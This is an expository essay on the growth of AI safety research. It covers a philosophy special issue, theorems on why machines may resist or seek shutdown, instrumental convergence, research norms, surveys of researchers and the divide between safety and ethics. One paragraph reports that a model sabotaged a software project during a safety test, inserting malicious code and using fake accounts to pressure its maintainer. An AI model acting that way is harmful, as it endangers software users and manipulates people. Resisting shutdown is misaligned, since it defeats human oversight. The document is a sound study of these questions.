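The philosophy issue began with a 2023 fellowship for philosophers to work on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that released that year's statement on extinction, ran the fellowship and lists the special issue among its results (CAIS, 2023). It names the editors as Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers, and Dan Hendrycks. According to Rutgers, Kirk-Giannini held a CAIS fellowship that year.

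The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 papers in the issue. Their subjects include lie detectors for language models, the welfare of AI systems, bias and bargaining. Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis is one of them. The opening paper, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, calls AI safety "an academic discipline".

Organised field-building helped produce this issue. Seven of the 22 papers have a first-named author whose work is mentioned on the fellowship's news page, and one of the editors co-wrote the opening paper. But the editors also issued a public call for papers, and they accepted papers that undermine the case for alarm, including one that came out of the fellowship.

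### Thornley on the off switch

MIRI's "Corrigibility" left open how to build a useful machine that neither resists nor seeks its own shutdown. Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" proves three theorems that show why this is hard. The theorems have precisely stated assumptions and cover a wider class of machines than MIRI's results did.

Take the chess robot again, and suppose it expects the following:

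| What the robot does | Chance that someone presses the button |
|---|---|
| Blocks the button | 10% |
| Leaves it alone | 50% |
| Encourages people to press it | 90% |

Thornley proved that if a robot meets six conditions, it does best to interfere with its shutdown button, whether it would rather keep playing or shut down. The conditions include that the robot thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a better chance of getting what it wants, and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

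The robot would leave the button alone if it had no preference about shutting down. Thornley's next theorem shows why a useful machine will rarely be so neutral. He imagined a machine that can run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. It must also prefer a short run with four facts to the long run with three, which gives it a reason to get the button pressed.

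There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The machine can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs, because each short run can be exactly as good as only one long run. It has a reason to interfere in the other 30 or more.

One might hope that tampering would be too much trouble. Thornley's last theorem concerns machines that are patient, meaning that they will accept less now in order to get more later. Here is an example with small numbers:

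1. The machine would rather find 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow than 5 today and 6 tomorrow.
2. It would rather find 5 today and 6 tomorrow than find 5 today and then be shut down.
3. So it would rather find 4 today and 8 tomorrow than find 5 today and then be shut down.

It will therefore give up a fact now to avoid being shut down later. The more patient the machine, the more it will give up. This is a problem because patience also makes a machine useful for long projects.

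A real AI system may not meet the conditions of these theorems, so the theorems don't prove that it will resist shutdown. But anyone who thinks a particular machine will leave its shutdown button alone now has to say which condition it doesn't meet. Thornley went through the conditions and found no easy way to avoid them. A machine that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless. Engineers could train a machine to dislike tampering, but with current methods they couldn't be sure that the dislike was strong enough or covered every form of tampering.

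Thornley is exploring whether a machine could do without the condition that it can always rank two outcomes or count them as exactly equal. People often can't. Someone torn between careers in law and music would probably still be torn if the law firm offered another £100 a year, whereas someone exactly indifferent would now choose law. A machine torn in this way between short and long runs could prefer more facts to fewer in a run of either length, without caring how long it ran. The theorems alone don't establish that engineers can train such a machine, but engineers can test for it by offering a system choices and recording what it picks.

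### Gallow on instrumental convergence

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligence reason to seek survival, resources and technology. The paper started as a draft from the CAIS fellowship.

Gallow first objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will try to get. A billion pounds would help most of us with our plans, but few of us try to become billionaires, because the effort and risk aren't worth it. Similarly, a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop new technology.

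To make the claim precise, Gallow imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. Each possible way the world could turn out gets a score for how much Sia wants it, and no outcome is likelier than another to score highly. Gallow then asked which choices Sia would probably make. Between any two options, the chances are even. With three or more options, or a series of choices, some biases appear:

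- **Sia tends to keep its options open.** Suppose it can take a prize now or wait and choose from nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will wait.
- **It tends to keep its desires.** Suppose that it can choose freely between *a* and *b* if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. Keeping them leads to whichever of two outcomes it likes better, and changing them leads to a single outcome. If all three are equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires two times in three.
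- **It slightly prefers plans that leave less to chance.**

The second of these biases supports Bostrom, but Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Keeping one's options open can mean risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Because roulette can lead to more choices, a Sia with random desires will often pick it. Gallow concluded that Bostrom's thesis was "mostly false" and only weakly supported the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

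The result depends heavily on what "random" means. In Gallow's model, knowing how much Sia wants one outcome tells us nothing about how much it wants any other. But a machine with an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, will value a world with a million of them about equally whether it made them on Tuesday or Wednesday, and steel will help it in both cases. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also noted that Gallow's argument assumes total ignorance about what the machine wants, and they considered the question still open. Gallow's model shows that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from rationality alone, but we can't use it to predict what a trained system will do, because developers don't choose goals at random.

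Thornley expects machines to interfere with their off switches, while Gallow finds no general drive to survive. These views don't necessarily conflict, because Thornley's theorems allow a machine to seek shutdown as well as avoid it, and they concern useful machines, whose desires would be far from random.

### What each kind of article can establish

Editors and referees have to judge these contributions differently.

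| Kind of article | What a referee can check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy article, such as that by Bengio and colleagues | Whether the sources support the claims and the proposals are practical | Evidence that the proposals are unnecessary or would do harm |
| Experiment, such as Betley's | The design, data and statistics | Other researchers repeat it and get a different result |
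| Philosophical argument, such as that of Thornley or Gallow | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | A premise turns out to be false of real systems |

Betley's experiment produced the most solid finding of these, but it covers only the models his team tested. Thornley's theorems apply to machines nobody has built yet, provided those machines meet the theorems' conditions. Gallow ended by calling for careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, which philosophers can't discover by proof. Governments have to decide what to require of companies before either the experiments or the theory is complete, and policy articles are written for that situation.

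More journals are now open to such work. *Philosophical Studies* has invited papers for another special issue, on superintelligent robots (Gordon 2025, *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*). *AI and Ethics* asked for articles on the safety and governance of AI agents by May 2026, in a call that Dias circulated to philosophers (2026, *CFP*). A new journal, *Philosophy of AI*, is free for readers and authors. Its first volume opens with the article by Cappelen and his co-authors (Löhr, *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*).

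### Why so much stays outside journals

Journals are slow to publish. Gallow had a draft in June 2023, and the special issue came out in 2025. By the time *Nature* published Betley's study, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with newer models, and the article already included a review of later research with similar findings, as El Espectador's *¿Esclavizar a los humanos?* noted. Researchers therefore post preprints, and many of their colleagues never need the journal version.

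For some research, a delay in publication could be dangerous. In July 2026, during a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October, AISI (2026) published its analysis of the causes on its own website, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Other organisations that run such tests needed this information quickly. However, AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a stake in the failure it was investigating.

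Safety cases don't fit easily into journals either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, proposed templates that link each claim, such as that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack, to an argument and the evidence for it. Developers would have to revise the case whenever the model changed, but a journal article stays the same after publication. A company that uses somebody else's model may not even know when the model has changed.

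Other researchers prefer forums on principle. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Pablo (2022), a contributor to that site's wiki, quotes the founders as saying that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but that they thought an online forum would allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Some researchers also doubt that publishing in journals has much benefit. In a discussion of *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, one commenter with several physics publications recalled that the only useful thing a referee had ever done was point out a typo.

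### Proposals for stricter standards

The case for more checking is that safety papers often have to show that a system won't do something. Most machine-learning papers show that a system can do something, which takes only a few good examples to support. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, a researcher can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. With a million such requests a day, that could still mean 3,000 daily failures. The real rate could be higher if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

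In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argued that the field's habits don't match this task. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim.

Navaie classified only ten papers, and did so alone. But if a quarter of all alignment papers had such verification, a random sample of ten would contain none of them only about 6% of the time, so the practice is probably uncommon. The measure is a little unfair, though, because a paper can hardly cite a replication of a result that nobody has seen yet. It would be better to check a few years later whether anyone had tried to repeat the work.

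Navaie proposed a code of eight principles, including openness about data and methods, full reporting of failures, and independent verification. The requirements become stricter as more depends on the claim:

| Kind of claim | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Early ideas | Label guesses as guesses, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Results meant to guide other research | Set out the analysis in advance, report failures and give others what they need to repeat the work |
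| Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception | Have independent researchers repeat the work or try to break it |
| Claims used to justify releasing a system or adopting a policy | Follow all eight principles, with records that outsiders can inspect |

Researchers could keep dangerous details secret, but a committee with at least one outside expert would have to sign a statement explaining why and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. This would make it harder for a company to use safety as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing result.

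Navaie reports that a trial of the scoring system on eight papers produced consistent scores. This shows that people can apply the code, but not that it would improve research. Adopting the code would take time and money, and a laboratory that adopted it alone might fall behind its competitors. Navaie acknowledges this and suggests that journals, funders and laboratories adopt it together.

Other researchers want to fix the review process. In April 2026, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues published *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a journal devoted to alignment. They thought that workshops filter papers poorly and do little for a researcher's career, and that on forums only the most popular posts get thorough expert review. The new journal would pay referees, who usually work unpaid and anonymously, and credit them by name. Referees would also write an abstract of each paper for readers.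 The journal would automate some of the work to speed up publication.

The founders still had to decide which subjects the journal would cover. One reader of *An Alignment Journal* objected that much of the work the founders wanted was theoretical AI safety and had little to do with giving machines human values. Riedel thought it was risky for a new technical journal to also publish papers from fields with less objective standards, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". He added that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it.

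## Is the research that became mainstream the same as the concern of 2009?

The philosophers who prove theorems about off switches are clearly working on the concern of 2009. Most conference papers are harder to classify. A doctoral student who finds a new way to trick a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock will probably call the work AI safety, but may never have thought about superintelligence.

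There are two plausible accounts of how AI safety research became mainstream. Researchers may have made the original problem precise enough to work on and then adopted it, in which case recent papers should address the early questions in new words. Or people who already studied robustness, explanation and security may have taken over the name, while the worry about machines escaping human control stayed marginal. In that case, recent papers should address the questions those fields were already studying in 2009.

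### Old questions in new words

The vocabulary has changed almost completely. Early writers discussed "Friendly AI", "drives" and "volition". Silva and co-author Serena Oduro classed some conference abstracts from 2020 to 2025 as safety, and the most frequent terms for harm in those abstracts include "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", a trick that gets a chatbot to break its rules.

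Many of the questions are the same, though researchers have taken up some far more than others:

| Early question | Where it appears now | How far researchers have taken it up |
|---|---|---|
| What if a machine pursues the goal its designers wrote down, not the one they meant? | Reward hacking, learning from human feedback | Widely |
| What if it learns something its designers didn't intend? | Distributional shift, emergent misalignment | Widely |
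| How can people judge a plan they can't follow? | Scalable oversight | Moderately |
| Would it let people switch it off? | Corrigibility | A few computer scientists and philosophers |
| Would it behave well only while it was weak? | Scheming and deception | Very little: 14 papers in Silva and Oduro's count |
| Could people confine it? | Control | A handful of conference papers |
| How fast could it improve itself? | Forecasting | Hardly at all at conferences |

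The popular research questions concern problems that ordinary products already have. For example, any company that sells a chatbot has to deal with a model that flatters its users because flattery scores well. Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers concerned scheming, dangerous abilities, biological weapons or the control of a hostile AI. But companies and government institutes publish many of their tests for loss of control on their own websites, so counting conference papers understates the amount of this work.

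Research on jailbreaks also addresses a different danger from the one Bostrom described. It protects against people who want the model to do harm, while in Bostrom's argument the danger is the machine's own goal, even if everyone around it means well. A filter that refuses to teach burglars about locks does not stop a model from trying to acquire more computers. Some methods, such as tools that read a model's internal activity, could help with both.

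Each account is right about part of the field. Researchers adopted the problem of giving a machine the right goal, usually without the focus on superintelligence that made it seem urgent in 2009. Much of the work on attacks and defences extends computer security to a new kind of program. The questions that worried the early writers most are still among the least studied.

### Is a broad definition better?

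Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) against equating AI safety with preventing extinction. They thought this would exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

They supported this with a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't mention a need for safe AI or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted by the kind of risk each addressed.

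The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, including how to train an image classifier when some photographs are mislabeled. The smallest contained much of the work closest to the concern of 2009, on machines that resist correction, rewrite their own code or tamper with their own rewards. It also contained the few papers on existential risk itself. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, and added that existential risk still deserves study.

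The search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is the ordinary statistical word for a method that copes with noise and outliers, so a search for it will turn up many papers about noise and outliers. The smallest group also leaves out some relevant work, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put research on learning human preferences under another heading. They ran their search just before the sharp rise in safety papers in 2024. The review is good evidence that a large body of practical safety research exists, but much weaker evidence about how the field divides its effort today.

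A broad label can also hide neglect of the hardest problems. A government might learn that one machine-learning paper in twelve is about safety and decide that the subject has enough money, even if most of those papers are about training classifiers on badly labelled photographs and hardly anyone is working on how to supervise a machine more capable than its supervisors. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh took the small number of papers on such machines as a sign of the field's breadth, but someone worried about superintelligence could cite the same number as evidence of neglect.

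One remedy is to give the narrower problem its own name. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used the term "existential safety" in examining how AI could lead to human extinction and which technical research might make that less likely. A broad definition of safety is probably better for persuading engineers and legislators that safety concerns them, but a narrow one is more useful for deciding what to fund next.

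### What AI researchers believe

Someone can study a narrow technical problem because of a much larger worry, so it also matters what researchers believe. Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts followed in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the results for 2023. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London questioned an even larger group, as O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

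| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of the 549 people invited | How likely is each of five long-run outcomes of human-level AI? | Average of 18% for the worst, an existential catastrophe |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues, 15% of those contacted | Almost the same, with human extinction as an example of the worst outcome | Median 5%, average 9% |
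| | | How likely is future AI to cause human extinction or something similar? | Median 5%, average 16% |
| | | How likely is this within 100 years? | Median 5%, average 14% |
| | | How likely is it because people can't control advanced AI? | Median 10%, average 19% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, 4% of those invited | What one thing worries you most about AI? | 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment or control |

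The fall from 18% to 9% may reflect different samples rather than growing optimism. About two-thirds of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from the specialist conferences that Etzioni objected to. The highly cited AI researchers in their survey gave the worst outcome a probability of 8%, close to the later 9%.

The median probability of extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in any way. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so no one gave both answers. The dates were just as sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116.

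Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who did not. The 5% shows that a typical respondent in 2023 was unwilling to put the chance of catastrophe near zero, but given these limits, it is not a measurement of the danger.

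AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by noting that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the medians for all four versions were 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the figure didn't come from one odd wording. It doesn't rule out that asking for percentages affected the answers, because all four versions asked for them.

Who answers matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the responses to a nearly identical question from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer was about 50%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of people who had volunteered to forecast AI progress, three-quarters of whom gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 38% gave at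 least 10%.

Careless reporting can add to the confusion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" progress best described events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

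O’Donovan and colleagues objected to this approach. They thought AI Impacts, which has a particular interest in existential risk, had treated researchers as though they could see the future and had given them too little room to say what else concerned them. When they asked their own open question, the answers varied widely. The most common concerns were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), and even "hype" was mentioned more often than existential risk. They concluded that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

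Their survey has problems too. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it. They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand, and several categories overlap. Adding "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" to existential risk and alignment brings the total to about 10%, roughly the same as malicious use. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the language of existential risk had spread well beyond the people who first used it, even though few people put that risk first.

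The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake news, which is already a problem.

AI Impacts also asked about Russell's version of the alignment problem, and the results, though less famous, are more useful for judging continuity. More than half of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

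Respondents also accepted some parts of the early argument more readily than others. About 82% thought it likely that at least some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the 11 listed traits that the median respondent considered less likely than not.

Opinion on the intelligence explosion is further from that of the 2009 panel, which reported "overall skepticism". The median survey respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the answer didn't change after ChatGPT's release. But the question assumed that machines already did nearly all research, and asked only whether technology would then advance more than ten times faster within five years. Both big surveys took place before the agent incidents of 2026, so they may already be out of date.

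### How well do experts know the arguments?

Experts may reject an argument or may never have heard it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which by asking 111 people in AI how well they knew certain terms. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most respondents were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers.

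| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Unfamiliar jargon is also normal in a field this large. About 41% lacked that level of familiarity with Markov random fields, an established machine learning tool.

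People can hold an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what Omohundro argued in 2008. But 35% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

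Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the worry could equally have come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

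Field also gave each person a short passage to read, either one by Russell or an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much. This is some evidence against the idea that ignorance causes the scepticism, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The sample was also small. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

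Safety researchers don't all share the concern of 2009 either. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety*, all of whom took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The most common scenario they described was a takeover by a misaligned machine, but only seven accepted it to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Others expected a slower decline through extreme inequality, failing institutions or people gradually losing influence. Several thought the field had been too insular and had relied too much on theory. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the interviews probably understate support for the original view.

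### How safety and ethics grew apart

AI ethics has a different history from AI safety. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to fears that machines might endanger humanity, and fairness research to people who analysed large data sets and noticed that decisions based on them could repeat old prejudices. Interest in fairness grew after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software used in decisions about detaining people before trial. A workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, then grew into FAccT, a separate conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

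Researchers in the two fields can see different causes for the same failure. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* that an American health programme's algorithm was referring too few Black patients for extra care. The algorithm used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. A safety researcher would recognise the same fault as in the vacuum robot, a score that differs from what the designers wanted. An ethics researcher would also ask why hospitals had spent less on these patients, and who had decided that cost was a fair measure. Correcting the score would help, but the unequal spending would remain.

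*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship, describes a complaint from each side. Critics of safety research argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Critics of ethics research argue that demands for justice are often too general for engineers to act on.

Their figures suggest a real but modest separation. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five co-author steps, compared with the 21.5% they would have expected if the labels made no difference. They also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at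 random, so most of this dependence comes from the way a few prolific researchers connect any large network.

The wider field may not care much whether AI safety research includes work on bias. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and for some respondents they included work on bias in their examples of such research. This made no significant difference to the answers, and 70% of respondents overall wanted safety research to have more priority.

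### The argument about race

Silva and Oduro think the boundary does great damage. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western societies treat one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. If safety researchers do this too, they will call a harm a catastrophe when it could reach him but bias when it falls on Black people, however severe it is.

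The researchers' definitions helped produce the finding that no safety paper named Black communities, so they also looked for evidence that depends less on how they classified papers. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

They also found that about 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements of models, while about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Research on harm to Black communities depends much more on interviewing or testing people and examining systems in use, so a safety researcher who only runs benchmarks could miss this kind of harm.

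Practical obstacles explain some of the difference. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that research with people was valuable, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value such research less and worked less often with other disciplines.

The boundary also affects companies' rules. Most safety frameworks from leading AI developers set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

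Prominent people on the safety side have usually replied that extinction is the greater danger. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing us was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Tegmark said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction would be worse, and it would kill Black people too. That is a reason to work on preventing it, but it doesn't justify leaving racial harm out of AI safety, and the argument persuades only those who think extinction is reasonably likely.

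Safety researchers have a stronger reply, that fields can divide the work. Someone who studies how to detect deception in a neural network is trying to protect everyone, and has no more reason to mention race in an abstract than an engineer who tests bridge cables. In Silva and Oduro's own data, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm. The growth of safety research also didn't push out research on race. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 and kept roughly the same share of ethics research. Putting everything under one name would also make it harder to see which problems lack researchers.

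This reply works for research on deception but not for every safety method. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxic-language filters, and the training meant to make models behave well, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that treats an ordinary sentence as abuse because of its dialect has an unintended side effect. Safety researchers have studied such effects since Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, but the conferences published the papers Silva and Oduro found as ethics research.
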